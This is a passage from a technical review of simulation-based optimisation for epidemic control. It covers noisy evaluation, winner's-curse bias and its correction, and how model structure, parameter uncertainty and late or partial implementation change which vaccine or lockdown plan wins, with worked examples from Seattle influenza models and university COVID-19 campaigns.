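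A common remedy is to score the surviving parent again in every generation. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) does this so that one extreme score cannot influence the search for long. Flageat and Cully describe a version that needs fewer evaluations. The program re-scores a stored solution only when a new one might replace it, and the new solution must have been evaluated as many times as the stored one. The evolution strategy of Shaw and colleagues avoids the problem in part by replacing all the parents each generation.

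Re-scoring can also do harm. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analyse a simple algorithm that keeps one string of n zeros and ones, mutates it, and accepts the mutant if it scores at least as well. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and noise sometimes flips a digit just before scoring. If the algorithm re-scores the parent in every round, it works only when the noise rate falls roughly as 1/n² as n grows. They prove that an algorithm that keeps the parent's original score finds the best string in time proportional to n², as it would without noise, even when noise affects a constant fraction of the evaluations.

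Each re-scoring gives noise another chance to make a good parent look bad, and the algorithm may then replace it with something worse. A parent with an undeservedly high score blocks progress only until mutation produces a string whose true score is as high. In an epidemic search, by contrast, every score contains noise, and there may be no allocation good enough to match the luckiest score. The proof also concerns how fast the algorithm finds the best string, so even where it applies, a planner would still need a new estimate of the winner's loss.

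### Scoring the finalists again

The simplest way to get an unbiased forecast is to run the winner again with random seeds that the search never used. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that if one set of estimates picks the option and a second, independent set predicts its value, the prediction matches the true value on average. In the 1,000-allocation example, 100 fresh runs of the winner would give about 20 per cent, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, instead of the original 16.8 per cent.

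The fresh runs correct the forecast only if the planner does not also use them to choose the winner. If the planner re-scores 20 finalists over 100 fresh runs each and adopts the one with the lowest new score, the selection bias returns on a smaller scale. If all the finalists had a true value of 20 per cent, the winning score would average about 19.3 per cent, and the planner would need a third set of runs to correct it.

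Forecasting is harder with a fixed set of data, because observations saved for the forecast can't be used to make the choice. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, tested ways round this on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The plain average on the data used for the choice made the portfolios look too good. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses on four-fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, made them look too bad, because each choice used less data. Their own method calculates the bias with a formula and subtracts it. An epidemic planner can usually take the simpler approach of running new replications, which requires only computing time.

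Rerunning the winning allocation with fresh seeds corrects its forecast, but does not recover a better allocation that the search discarded earlier because of unlucky runs. Keeping better allocations in the search requires more accurate comparisons along the way.

### Giving rival allocations the same luck

A search needs the difference between two allocations more than it needs either score. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, start from the standard formula for the variance of a difference between outcomes X and Y:

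var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y)

If the results of two allocations each have a standard deviation of 4 points and their runs are independent, the difference between a pair of runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If paired runs tend to be severe together, their results are positively correlated and the difference varies less. A correlation of 0.9 reduces its standard deviation to 1.8 points, so the planner needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

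In most agent-based models, using the same seed for both runs does not ensure that they differ only because of the intervention. The program draws its random numbers from a single list, in order. Suppose that vaccination prevents one infection, so the program no longer draws a number to decide how long that person stays ill. The next person then receives that number, and everyone after them also receives a different number than in the run without vaccination. From that point, the two epidemics differ by chance as well as because of the vaccine.

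Klein and colleagues give each kind of decision its own list of random numbers and each simulated person a fixed place in each list. To decide whether one person infects another, the program combines the two people's numbers, so the result does not depend on who else is in the simulation. They tested the method by simulating an outbreak with and without a vaccine. With 5 per cent of people vaccinated, the method needed less than a tenth as many runs as shared seeds alone to reach the same precision. With 90 per cent vaccinated, it needed only about 20 per cent fewer runs, because vaccinating that many people changes almost everybody's course through the epidemic.

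This pattern should suit the last stages of a search, when the remaining candidates often differ by only a few doses, but Klein and colleagues did not test it inside a search. Existing simulators may need substantial rewriting to use it. A search that reuses one set of random numbers throughout can also produce an allocation that suits those particular outbreaks, so the final score should come from new seeds. For example, the allocation might vaccinate a school that the infection happens to reach early in most of those outbreaks.

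### Spending runs where the choice is close

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics concerned with finding the best of a limited number of simulated options. *A Review of Sequential Decision Making via Simulation* (2023) describes one standard approach, which guarantees a chosen probability of picking the true best option, provided that it beats the others by at least a margin called the indifference zone. A smaller margin requires many more runs. With independent runs and a standard deviation of 4 points, a planner who wants a 95 per cent probability of picking the better of two allocations needs about 87 runs of each if they differ by one point and about 350 if they differ by half a point.

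Giving every allocation the same number of runs wastes many runs on allocations that are clearly worse. Libin and colleagues compared this uniform approach with methods that give more runs to the allocations competing for first place. They had vaccine for about 4.5 per cent of a simulated Seattle, and each of five age groups was either included or left out, giving 32 allocations. To establish which allocation was best, they ran each one 1,000 times at each of six values of R0. Vaccinating only schoolchildren was best at all six. A run took about ten and a half minutes, so the 32,000 runs for a single R0 would have taken one processor about 230 days.

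The best method tested, top-two Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for the average outcome of each allocation. At every step it draws one random value from each distribution. Half the time it simulates the allocation with the best draw. Otherwise it redraws until a different allocation comes first and simulates that one. It then updates that allocation's distribution with the result. Clearly bad allocations almost never come first, so they get few runs. The method needed a third to half as many runs as the uniform approach to find the schoolchildren-only plan with the same success rate. It also gave a cautious estimate of the probability that its recommendation was right.

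A genetic algorithm may try thousands of options, far more than thirty-two. *Using Ranking and Selection to “Clean Up” after Simulation Optimization* proposes letting the search finish and then applying a statistical procedure to the candidates it encountered. Eckman and Henderson show in *Challenges in Applying Ranking and Selection After Search* that reusing the search's runs to save time can break the procedure's guarantee. A search creates new candidates near those that have scored well. If many finalists descend from E, then E probably scored well, whether or not by luck, so its old runs are no longer a fair sample. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) notes that starting again with new runs may take too much computation.

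### Discounting good scores

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates themselves with Bayesian statistics, which combines each score with what the planner knows about allocations in general. Let m be the average true loss of the candidates, τ the standard deviation of their true losses, and s the standard error of a score. If losses and errors are normally distributed, the best estimate for allocation x is

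[τ² / (τ² + s²)] Ĵ(x) + [s² / (τ² + s²)] m

This is a weighted average that pulls, or shrinks, each score towards m, and the pull is stronger when the score is noisier.

Suppose 1,000 allocations have true attack rates that vary around 20 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each is scored over enough runs (16) that the standard error is also 1 point. The lowest score will be about 15.4 per cent. Because the two spreads are equal, shrinkage gives equal weight to this score and the 20 per cent mean. The corrected estimate is therefore 17.7 per cent, which is also the winner's true attack rate on average. The best of the 1,000 allocations has a true attack rate of about 16.8 per cent. Shrinkage therefore removes the average shortfall of 2.3 points from the estimate but leaves a regret of about 0.9 points, the gap between the winner and the best allocation.

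Shrinkage does not reduce the regret when all allocations have had the same number of runs, because it moves every score the same proportion of the way towards the mean and leaves the ranking unchanged. With unequal numbers of runs, it can change the winner. An allocation that shows 15 per cent after four runs has a standard error of 2 points, and shrinkage moves its estimate to 19. One that shows 18 per cent after 64 runs has a standard error of half a point, and its estimate moves only to 18.4, so it now has the lower estimate and wins.

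The planner has to estimate m and τ, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the bias returns if they are wrong. If τ is too large, the formula hardly shrinks anything. A genetic algorithm makes them hard to estimate, since its later candidates should be better than the random ones it started with. Shrinking the later candidates' scores towards the first generation's average would make good allocations look worse than they are.

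Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested shrinkage on real data at Meta. They compared the estimate from each of 167 experiments with a second measurement from a paired replication. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by about 12 per cent compared with taking the results at face value, and a version that adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment reduced it by 21 per cent. This shows that shrinkage can improve forecasts in practice. However, Meta's experiments measured real users, whereas repeated simulator runs measure only the simulator.

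### Error that more runs leave in place

Without the assumption of a perfect simulator, the shortfall has two parts:

J_R(x̂) − Ĵ(x̂) = [J_R(x̂) − J_M(x̂)] + [J_M(x̂) − Ĵ(x̂)]

The second bracket is sampling error, which enough replications will reduce to almost nothing. The first bracket is model error, including error from parameters estimated from too little data. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) divides one budget between collecting more data and running more simulations, because only data can correct such parameters. If an allocation's true attack rate is 20 per cent and the simulator understates it by 3 percentage points, 10,000 runs will put it at 17 per cent with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points.

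## Model structure that changes which allocation wins

A simulator's structure is its set of assumptions about who meets whom, how an infection develops and what an intervention changes. Errors in these assumptions seldom affect every allocation equally, so they can change which allocation wins. If a model treats a city as evenly mixed when its people spend their days in households, classrooms and offices, its estimates of the benefit of vaccinating a schoolchild and a pensioner will be wrong by different amounts. Dalgıç and colleagues measured the effect of model structure by searching for the best use of the same vaccine supply in two models of Seattle.

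### Two models of Seattle

The agent-based model was FluTE. The compartmental model used the same five age groups: preschool children, schoolchildren, young adults (19–29), adults (30–64) and people aged 65 or over. Among unvaccinated people, the rate at which someone in group i catches the virus from group j is

λ_ij = Φ_ij β_j (I_j + E_j/2) / N_j

Φ_ij is the contact rate between the groups, β_j is the transmission rate and N_j is the size of group j. I_j is the number of infected people with symptoms, and E_j is the number without symptoms, who are half as infectious. People mix evenly within each group, so in the model a ten-year-old is as likely to catch influenza from a child across the city as from a school-age sibling.

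To calibrate the compartmental model, Dalgıç and colleagues ran FluTE 100 times without vaccination and averaged the number of new infections on each day. They then adjusted the compartmental model's contact rates, transmission rates and initial number of infected people until its daily infections closely matched those averages in every age group. The calibration seems to have compensated for differences in structure between the two models. Every FluTE run began with ten infected people, but the fitted compartmental model began with about 19 when R0 was 1.2, 8 when it was 1.6 and 5 when it was 1.8 or more.

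The researchers searched each model separately using mesh-adaptive direct search, a type of grid search, rather than a genetic algorithm. The choice of algorithm matters little for the main result, because a genetic algorithm that found the same allocations would have led to the same losses.

In the base case, R0 is 1.6, there is enough vaccine for 30 per cent of the city, and vaccination starts on the first day of the epidemic. For everyone under 65, the vaccine reduces the chance of infection by 40 per cent, the chance of symptoms after infection by 67 per cent and the chance of passing on the virus by 40 per cent. The researchers scored the winning allocations from both models over 100 replications of FluTE.

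| Loss to minimise | Winner in the compartmental model | Winner in FluTE | Loss in FluTE (compartmental winner, FluTE winner) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 87% of schoolchildren | 99% of schoolchildren, 34% of young adults | $23.2 million, $6.5 million | below 0.001 |
| Infections | All preschool and schoolchildren, 9% of young adults | 89% of preschool children, all schoolchildren, 9% of young adults, 1% of each older group | 1,170, 945 | 0.117 |
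| Deaths | All preschool and schoolchildren, 9% of young adults | 5% of preschool children, 97% of schoolchildren, 50% of young adults, 2–3% of older groups | 10.7, 9.9 | 0.584 |
| Years of life lost | All preschool and schoolchildren, 9% of young adults | 21% of preschool children, 98% of schoolchildren, 50% of young adults, 1% of adults | 460, 368 | 0.094 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two allocations were equally good. Only the cost difference is too large to attribute to chance.

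The costs come mostly from infections. Vaccinating one person costs about $37, and treating one unvaccinated case costs between $275 and $493. The schoolchildren-only plan uses about 109,000 of the 169,000 available doses, and the larger plan that won in FluTE uses about 148,000. The smaller plan therefore saves about $1.5 million on vaccination, but in FluTE it leaves an epidemic that costs about $19 million, compared with $1 million under the larger plan. At roughly $300 per infection, those costs correspond to about 60,000 and 3,000 infections. If FluTE were the real Seattle, a planner who trusted the compartmental model would have a regret of at least $16.7 million.

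### Why the smaller programme looked sufficient

In an evenly mixed population, an epidemic shrinks once the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/R0, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. A planner who pays for every dose wants to stop vaccinating just past this threshold. Dalgıç and colleagues found that the threshold was lower in the compartmental model than in FluTE. Vaccinating 87 per cent of schoolchildren contained the epidemic in the compartmental model but not in FluTE. They think even mixing is the likely reason, though they did not separate its effect from that of FluTE's randomness.

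The calibration may explain why even mixing lowers the threshold. Chao and colleagues found that an epidemic in FluTE makes fewer people ill than an evenly mixed one with the same R0. In a population of households and classrooms, many of an infected child's contacts have already caught the virus from someone else in the same group. This happens less in an evenly mixed model, so the model can match FluTE's case numbers only if its virus is less contagious, and therefore easier to stop.

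A population without age groups gives an idea of the size of the effect. If a share A of an evenly mixed population eventually catches the virus, then

R0 = −ln(1 − A) / A

In FluTE, an R0 of 1.6 makes about 33 per cent of Seattle ill. Since a third of infected people never develop symptoms, about 49 per cent must have been infected. An evenly mixed model with the same R0 would infect 64 per cent, and it needs an R0 of only 1.37 to infect 49 per cent. With a perfect vaccine given at random, the vaccination threshold, 1 − 1/R0, is 27 per cent for an R0 of 1.37 and 37.5 per cent for an R0 of 1.6. The thresholds in the two Seattle models will differ from these because the vaccine is imperfect and goes mostly to children, but the same reasoning applies.

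The harm from the error depended on the loss function. Extra doses carried no penalty when the aim was to minimise infections, deaths or years of life lost, so both searches used almost the whole supply, and overestimating the benefit of a dose made little difference. But when the aim was to minimise cost, a planner could save money by leaving doses unused, and the same overestimate led to a programme that was too small.

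A planner who cannot tell which model is closer to the truth has a good reason to buy the extra doses that the larger plan requires. If the compartmental model were accurate, the larger plan would also contain the epidemic, because it covers more schoolchildren and adds young adults, and it would waste at most $1.5 million on unnecessary vaccinations. If FluTE is accurate, the smaller plan costs $16.7 million more than the larger one.

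### Where the choice of model mattered less

The winning allocations from FluTE did better than the compartmental ones mainly when R0 was between 1.4 and 2.2. In this range, vaccinating 30 per cent of the city can contain the epidemic if the vaccine goes to the right people. At an R0 of 1.2, many allocations contain it, and above 2.2 hardly any do. In both cases, the gap between the two models' winners was usually small, and the compartmental winner sometimes did better.

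There was one exception, at an R0 of 2.4, when the supply was too small to contain the epidemic in FluTE. The best way to reduce deaths was then to vaccinate mainly preschool children and young adults, who had the highest death rates in the model. The compartmental model's winning allocation still covered all the schoolchildren. FluTE's winning allocations did 7 per cent better than the compartmental model's on deaths and 9 per cent better on years of life lost.

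With vaccine for 20 or 40 per cent of the city, the allocations that won in the compartmental model did better on deaths and years of life lost than those found in FluTE. Dalgıç and colleagues suspect this is because the FluTE search was limited to 1,000 candidates. At 20 per cent, few allocations can contain the epidemic, so a short search may miss them. At 40 per cent, many allocations work well, and the search may get stuck at one that no small change improves.

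FluTE's winning allocations also vary in ways that look like chance. When the researchers minimised years of life lost, the winner covered 21 per cent of preschool children if vaccination started immediately, 93 per cent if it started after 10 days, 36 per cent after 20 days and 1 per cent after 40 days. A longer delay is unlikely to make preschool children more important at first and then less important. Some of the difference between the two models' winners therefore probably comes from an imperfect search rather than from model structure. The deaths row of the table also suggests this, because one winner covers 5 per cent of preschool children and the other covers 100 per cent, yet expected deaths differ by less than one.

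The comparison also used FluTE both to choose allocations and to evaluate them, which favours the allocations chosen with it. It measures what a planner would lose by using the compartmental model if Seattle behaved exactly like FluTE.

The review *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* found that researchers who optimise epidemic policies use both agent-based and compartmental models. They often don't compare the two. *Epidemiological and economic impact of pandemic influenza in Chicago*, for example, used an agent-based model to set vaccine priorities and left the comparison with a compartmental model to future studies. In *Epidemiological models and COVID-19*, Iranzo and Pérez-González (2021) compare the two kinds for prediction, explanation and intervention, and conclude that the choice has to be made case by case. The Seattle results support this, since the faster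 model was good enough at an R0 of 1.2 but not at 1.6 for a planner who had to pay for each dose.

### Models that agree until something changes

Both Seattle models reproduced the same epidemic without vaccination but predicted different effects from vaccination. This can happen with any intervention, because an epidemic without it contains little information about its effect. Suppose that each case infects 1.5 people on average, a of them at school and b elsewhere. In a simple model, every combination with a + b = 1.5 produces the same number of cases, so calibrating to case counts determines the sum but not a or b individually. Yet closing the schools ends the epidemic if b is 0.9 and not if b is 1.2.

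Other kinds of data can narrow the possibilities. Chao and colleagues tuned the contact probabilities within FluTE's families to match a study of real households, in which 29.0 per cent of children exposed to an infected child at home caught influenza. The figure in FluTE is 28.6 per cent. They also matched the shares of transmission in different settings to earlier estimates.

A planner still needs to know how people will behave once the intervention starts. FluTE simulates a school closure by removing school contacts and doubling pupils' daytime contacts in their neighbourhood and community. A Covasim user can remove the school contacts without adding contacts elsewhere. Data from an epidemic in which schools stayed open cannot show which assumption is better, but the choice could determine whether closing schools beats another measure.

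*Modeling the Spread of COVID-19 in University Communities* (Herrmann, Liu and Milton, 2024) compared three models of a campus with 12,000 students and 2,000 teaching staff over a 119-day semester. The first was agent-based. The second was a compartmental model with 20 compartments, updated daily. The third and simplest used differential equations for nine compartments, with rates that stayed constant all semester. All three used the same parameter values where possible.

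| Total infections | Agent-based | Daily compartmental | Differential equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1,131 | 1,055 | 1,335 |
| Regular testing | 297 | 46 | 95 |
| 80% of classes online | 703 | 652 | 118 |
| Testing and 80% of classes online | 406 | 169 | 71 |
| Masks, vaccination and cleaner classroom air | 211 | 208 | 52 |

Without interventions, the agent-based and daily compartmental models differ by 76 infections, which is less than the standard deviation of 93 across agent-based runs. With regular testing, which includes contact tracing, isolation and quarantine, the agent-based model has more than six times as many infections as the daily compartmental one.

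This disagreement changes the ranking. Suppose the university could afford either regular testing or the package of masks, vaccination and cleaner air, but not both. The package is better in the agent-based model, with 211 infections against 297, while testing is better in the daily compartmental model, with 46 against 208. A university that relied on the daily compartmental model would therefore choose testing. If the agent-based model stood for the real campus, that choice would have a regret of 86 infections (297 − 211) and a shortfall of 251 (297 − 46).

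When the university already tests everyone, moving classes online increases infections in the agent-based and daily compartmental models but reduces them in the model based on differential equations. One possible reason for the increase is that contact tracers find many people through their classes. With fewer in-person classes, fewer people go into quarantine, and some of those who are missed infect others outside class.

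Some conclusions hold in all three models. Of the five single measures, testing leads to the fewest infections, and the combination of testing, masks, vaccination and cleaner air is the best of all twelve scenarios. But Herrmann and colleagues did not search for an optimal allocation, and they had no suitable campus data to judge the models against.

A model that fits past epidemics better can even be worse at predicting the effect of an intervention. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) studied surrogates, fast approximations that a planner can use in place of a slow simulator. Their simulator was an agent-based epidemic on a grid, where people catch the infection from their immediate neighbours. The researchers trained one version of each surrogate only on runs without a lockdown and another on runs with and without one.

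The most accurate surrogate combined differential equations with a neural network. One version was trained only on runs without lockdowns, and the other was also trained on runs with them. On new runs without lockdowns, the first version had about 30 per cent less error than the second. On a test set that included lockdowns, it had more than five times as much error as the second. In one example, it predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, but in the simulator the lockdown sharply reduced them. A planner who chose between the two versions by their fit to epidemics without lockdowns would have picked the one that was worse at predicting the effects of a lockdown.

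Here the simulator served as the real system, so the researchers could simulate as many lockdowns as they needed for training. A health department has data only on interventions that people have already tried, often several at once. Records from places that used the same measure at different times or strengths are therefore especially useful for calibration.

### Parameters estimated from too little data

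Even a model with the right structure needs values for parameters such as contact rates, infectious period length and vaccine efficacy. Planners must estimate these from limited data, and the errors carry over into the results. Simulation researchers call this input uncertainty. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* defines it as the increase in a simulation's output variance relative to a simulation that uses the exact input distributions.

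In an invented example, a planner can vaccinate either children or older people. If the planner vaccinates children, 50 people die when R0 is below 1.5, because the vaccination contains the epidemic, and 400 die otherwise. If the planner vaccinates older people, 150 die in either case. The best estimate of R0 is 1.4, so a simulator that uses this value predicts 50 deaths for the first option and 150 for the second, and the planner vaccinates the children.

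If the R0 estimate of 1.4 has a standard error of 0.2 and the uncertainty is normally distributed, there is a 31 per cent chance that R0 is above 1.5. Vaccinating children then leads to 158 deaths on average, so vaccinating older people is slightly better. If more data reduced the standard error to 0.1 without changing the estimate, the average for vaccinating children would fall to 106 deaths, and vaccinating them would be the better choice again. The decision can therefore depend on the precision of the estimate as well as its value.

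The choice also depends on how the planner deals with uncertainty. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* uses the "most probable best", the option most likely to be best given the data, and proves that under certain conditions it converges to the true best as data accumulate. With a standard error of 0.2, the most probable best is vaccinating children, which has a 69 per cent probability of being better. A planner who minimises average deaths, or deaths in the worst case, would vaccinate older people. Song (2019), in *Sequential Bayesian Risk Set Inference for Robust Discrete Optimization via Simulation*, points out that worst-case choices may be much too cautious for the real conditions, while an average does not show when the uncertainty is large.

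Song proposes checking the chosen option by finding its risk set, which contains every option that would beat it by more than a margin δ with a probability above α, given the data. Song's example is a queue whose manager decides how many customers it can hold, from 1 to 50. A longer queue serves more customers but makes them wait longer. The best capacity is 14, but a sample of 100 arrival times and 100 service times led to a choice of 17. With a margin of one unit of cost, the risk set for α = 5 per cent contained every capacity from 5 to 16. For α = 25 per cent it contained only 12 and 13, and for α = 30 per cent it was empty. An official could use the same check on an allocation preferred for reasons outside the model, such as ease of delivery.

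Input uncertainty, like any other error, does less harm when it affects rival allocations in the same way. In Song's terms, a positive correlation between two options' results makes it easier to decide whether one belongs in the other's risk set.

Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song (2025), in *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty*, show how much the difficulty of identifying the best option from a sample can vary. They built three artificial problems, each with two uncertain inputs and a known best option. For each problem and sample size, they drew 100 samples and counted how often the option that looked best in the sample was the true best.

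| Problem | 100 observations per input | 400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, easy comparison | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Three options, comparison very sensitive to the inputs | 32% | 50% | 57% |
| Ten options | 39% | 68% | 91% |

In the sensitive problem, choosing among the three options with 100 observations was no better than picking at random, and choosing with 1,600 observations was still wrong 43 per cent of the time. The number of options is therefore a poor guide to how much data a planner needs.

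Their method reports a set of options that should contain the best one with a chosen probability, 90 per cent in these tests. It considers many weightings of the observations that remain plausible given the data, and drops an option only if one other option beats it under all of them. In the problem with ten options, the less conservative of two versions kept an average of 3.8 options with 100 observations per input and 1.6 with 1,600, when it had enough simulation runs. Officials could choose among the remaining allocations on other grounds, or collect more data.

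Money spent on collecting data could instead pay for simulation. Ungredda, Pearce and Branke (2020), in *Bayesian Optimisation vs. Input Uncertainty Reduction*, note that a planner who spends too much on data may find a poor solution to an accurate simulator, while one who spends too little may find a compromise that does well on average over the plausible inputs but badly under the true ones. At each step, their algorithm estimates how much one more observation or one more simulation run would improve the final choice per unit of cost, and picks the one with the larger improvement.

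All of these methods take the structure of the simulator as given. Gonzalez-Hodar and colleagues assume that the best option in the simulator under the true input distributions is also best in the real system. One of their experiments shows how a wrong assumption about the inputs can affect a method. Customers passed through three service points in a row, and there were nine ways to add capacity. The service times clustered around two values, but an older method assumed that they followed an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common and longer ones steadily rarer. The less cautious version of that method included the true best option in its set 63 per cent of the time with 100 observations, but only 45 per cent of the time with 400, because the additional data made the set smaller without correcting the assumed distribution.

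## Late starts and people who do not comply

A simulator scores only the plan that the planner enters. Suppose the planner chooses the winning plan x, but the start slips by a week or some people ignore the rules, so the population gets a different plan, x′. Even if the simulator has the right structure and parameters, the loss is then J_M(x′). The difference between J_M(x′) and J_M(x) depends on how steeply the loss rises around x. J_M(x) does not measure this steepness, and a search that scores every plan as if people carried it out exactly does not favour plans that tolerate delays or non-compliance.

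### The best use of 28 days

Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, studied measures such as lockdowns that a society can keep up only for a limited time, τ. They used the SIR model, with S and I as shares of the population, and represented the measures by a factor b(t) between 0 and 1 that multiplies the contact rate β. The factor is 1 before and after the intervention, and 0 means that nobody infects anybody. The aim is to minimise peak prevalence, the largest share of the population infectious at once, because hospitals are under most strain at the peak. The burden of the measures is represented only by the limit on τ.

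They proved that the best plan always has the same form, whatever the values of R0, γ and τ. If the intervention starts at time t_i, then

b(t) = γ/(βS) from t_i to t_i + fτ

b(t) = 0 from t_i + fτ to t_i + τ

In the first phase, new infections equal recoveries, so prevalence stays level while the number of susceptible people falls. In the second phase, transmission stops and prevalence drops exponentially. The fraction of time spent holding prevalence level, f, grows with the length of the intervention. With an R0 of 3 and an average infectious period of 14 days, an intervention shorter than about ten days should consist of suppression alone.

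Without any intervention, this epidemic peaks with 30 per cent of the population infectious. A 28-day intervention of the best form reduces the peak to about 14 per cent. In the solution to the equations, the authorities wait until 14 per cent of the population is infectious and 22 per cent has already caught the virus, hold prevalence there for 17 days, and then stop all transmission for 11. The epidemic then grows again and peaks a second time, also at 14 per cent.

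No government could adjust transmission this finely from day to day, so Morris and colleagues tested simpler plans. They found that a constant level of restrictions for 28 days does nearly as well if the planner picks the best level and starting date. Stopping all transmission for the full 28 days gives a peak of about 16 per cent.

### Two peaks and a kink

The plan that stops all transmission shows most clearly why timing matters so much. Let I_i be the share of the population that is infectious when the intervention starts. Prevalence has grown up to that point and now falls, so the first peak is I_i itself. During the intervention nobody catches the virus, and the infectious share shrinks by a factor of e^(−γτ), which is 0.135 here. In the SIR model, each percentage point of infectious people removed in this way lowers the later peak by one point. The two peaks are therefore

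first peak = I_i

second peak = 0.300 − 0.865 I_i

The loss is the higher of the two peaks. Starting later raises the first peak and lowers the second, so the best starting point is the one that makes them equal, I_i = 0.161.

A loss made up of one rising line and one falling line has a kink at its lowest point, so the loss rises immediately on either side. Many other loss functions are almost flat near the optimum, where a small mistake adds almost nothing. Here, starting one day late adds about 1.4 percentage points to the peak, and starting one day early adds about 1.2. Morris and colleagues proved that the constant restrictions and the plan that first holds prevalence level have the same pair of equal peaks, so they are fragile for the same reason.

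The table gives the peaks calculated from the equations when the intervention stops all transmission for 28 days. The right-hand column adds a mild measure that lowers R0 by a quarter throughout the epidemic, and the best starting date for the 28-day intervention is recalculated for the slower spread.

| | Peak with R0 = 3 | Peak with R0 = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No 28-day intervention | 30.0% | 19.5% |
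| Starts on time | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| Starts a week early | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| Starts a week late | 25.5% | 14.6% |

With these parameters, stopping all transmission a week late still cuts the peak from 30 to 25.5 per cent, so the delay removes about two-thirds of the benefit. For the plan that holds prevalence level first, the delay raises the peak from about 14 to 23.5 per cent, a loss of about 60 per cent of the benefit. Morris and colleagues' statement that a week's delay leaves the peak barely lower than with no intervention is therefore too strong here, but it fits a faster epidemic. If people are infectious for 7 days on average instead of 14, and R0 is still 3, stopping all transmission a week late gives a peak of 29.9 per cent.

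Starting late is also worse than starting early because a late intervention begins at the epidemic's peak, when it can no longer prevent it. An early intervention delays the highest peak, which leaves time to add hospital beds, develop drugs or intervene again. In this model, a single wave with no rebound therefore shows that the authorities could have lowered the peak by starting sooner, not that they timed the intervention well.

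### Plans that survive a bad start

Morris and colleagues recommend acting early and strongly, and keeping a weaker measure in place throughout. The weaker measure helps because it slows the growth of infections. At the best starting date, prevalence rises by 1.4 points a day when R0 is 3, but by about 0.6 when it is 2.25. A week's delay then adds 4 points instead of 9. Even on its own, the weaker measure gives a lower peak (19.5 per cent) than a complete stop that comes three days late (about 20 per cent).

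However, this comparison ignores the burden of restrictions because the model does not include it. A measure that reduces contacts by a quarter for the whole epidemic lasts far longer than 28 days. A planner who had to weigh the burden of each day of restrictions might reasonably prefer the short intervention and accept the risk.

Aiming early takes no extra resources in this model. Suppose the planner knows that the start could slip by up to a week. If the planner orders a complete stop for the date that is best in the simulator, the peak could reach 25.5 per cent. Ordering it four days earlier limits the peak to about 21 per cent, because the intervention will then start at most four days early or three days late. The tradeoff is that the peak will also be about 21 per cent, instead of 16, if the start does not slip.

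In these calculations, the target system is the same SIR model with a different starting date. This isolates the effect of timing from every other error, but provides no evidence about how late real governments act. Morris and colleagues chose such a simple model deliberately, arguing that people could blame fragility in a more detailed model on some particular detail, whereas here it comes from the exponential growth that every new epidemic goes through. The choice of loss function also matters, because the loss has a kink only as a result of being the higher of two peaks. A planner who wanted to minimise total infections could face a smoother loss, and a few days' delay might then matter less.

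### A campus that tested everyone twice a week

The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign reopened in August 2020 with one of the most ambitious COVID-19 testing programmes in the United States. A team led by the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld and the civil engineer Ahmed Elbanna had simulated the programme beforehand. *Entry screening and multi-layer mitigation of COVID-19 cases* (Elbanna, Wong and colleagues, 2020) gave an early account of the model, and *Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) described it in full.

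The agent-based model simulates 46,850 students, teachers and other workers, who move between classrooms, libraries, cafés, bars and homes on individual schedules, with class times taken from real course records. An infectious person in a bar releases almost 40 times as much virus per hour as one sitting quietly in a lecture. The modellers knew that students would socialise, and had 7,000 of them go to bars or parties on Thursdays and at weekends.

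Everyone in the model takes a saliva test twice a week and gets the result after five hours. The test misses 11 per cent of infections. Contact tracers find only half of an infected person's close contacts. But people who test positive go into isolation and stop infecting others, and the contacts the tracers reach go into quarantine.

Ranoa and colleagues also estimated by hand how much the testing schedule matters. Infected people become infectious on about the third day and are most infectious on the fourth. With weekly tests, they spread on average about 70 per cent of their total virus before isolating. With two tests a week, they spread 45 per cent. Testing therefore multiplies the reproduction number by about 0.70 or 0.45. In the full simulation, twice-weekly tests, masks and distancing together lowered the reproduction number from nearly 3 to 0.35, and adding contact tracing and a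 phone app that warned people of exposure lowered it to 0.19.

### About 500, about 700 and 2,645

News reports disagree about how many cases the team forecast. Knight (2020), in *College Professors Made Models Showing How Bad COVID-19 Would Be on Campus*, reports a forecast of fewer than 500 for the whole semester. Illinois Newsroom's *What The University Of Illinois Learned From Reopening Amid The Pandemic* gives a maximum of 500 by the Thanksgiving break in late November, when teaching moved online. The local news site CU-CitizenAccess reported in September 2020 that the forecast was 500 to 700 cases by Thanksgiving, and 686 with the fullest set of measures.

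The figures of 686 cases and "fewer than 500" infections probably come from versions of one forecast. The 686 cases include about 200 students who would already be infected when they arrived, and without them 486 remain. This explanation doesn't appear in any of the reports, but Elbanna and colleagues confirm that their semester totals include the 200 arrivals.

Actual cases were several times higher than forecast. The Daily Illini's *Professors highlight issues with University's COVID-19 predictions* (2020) reported 2,645 cases between 15 August and 12 October, almost four times the forecast with half the semester still to go. Illinois Newsroom reported that the total later passed 3,800. That figure includes employees, while Elbanna and colleagues' totals are for infected students. But at least 3,091 of the cases were among students living on or near campus, so including employees explains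 only a small part of the gap.

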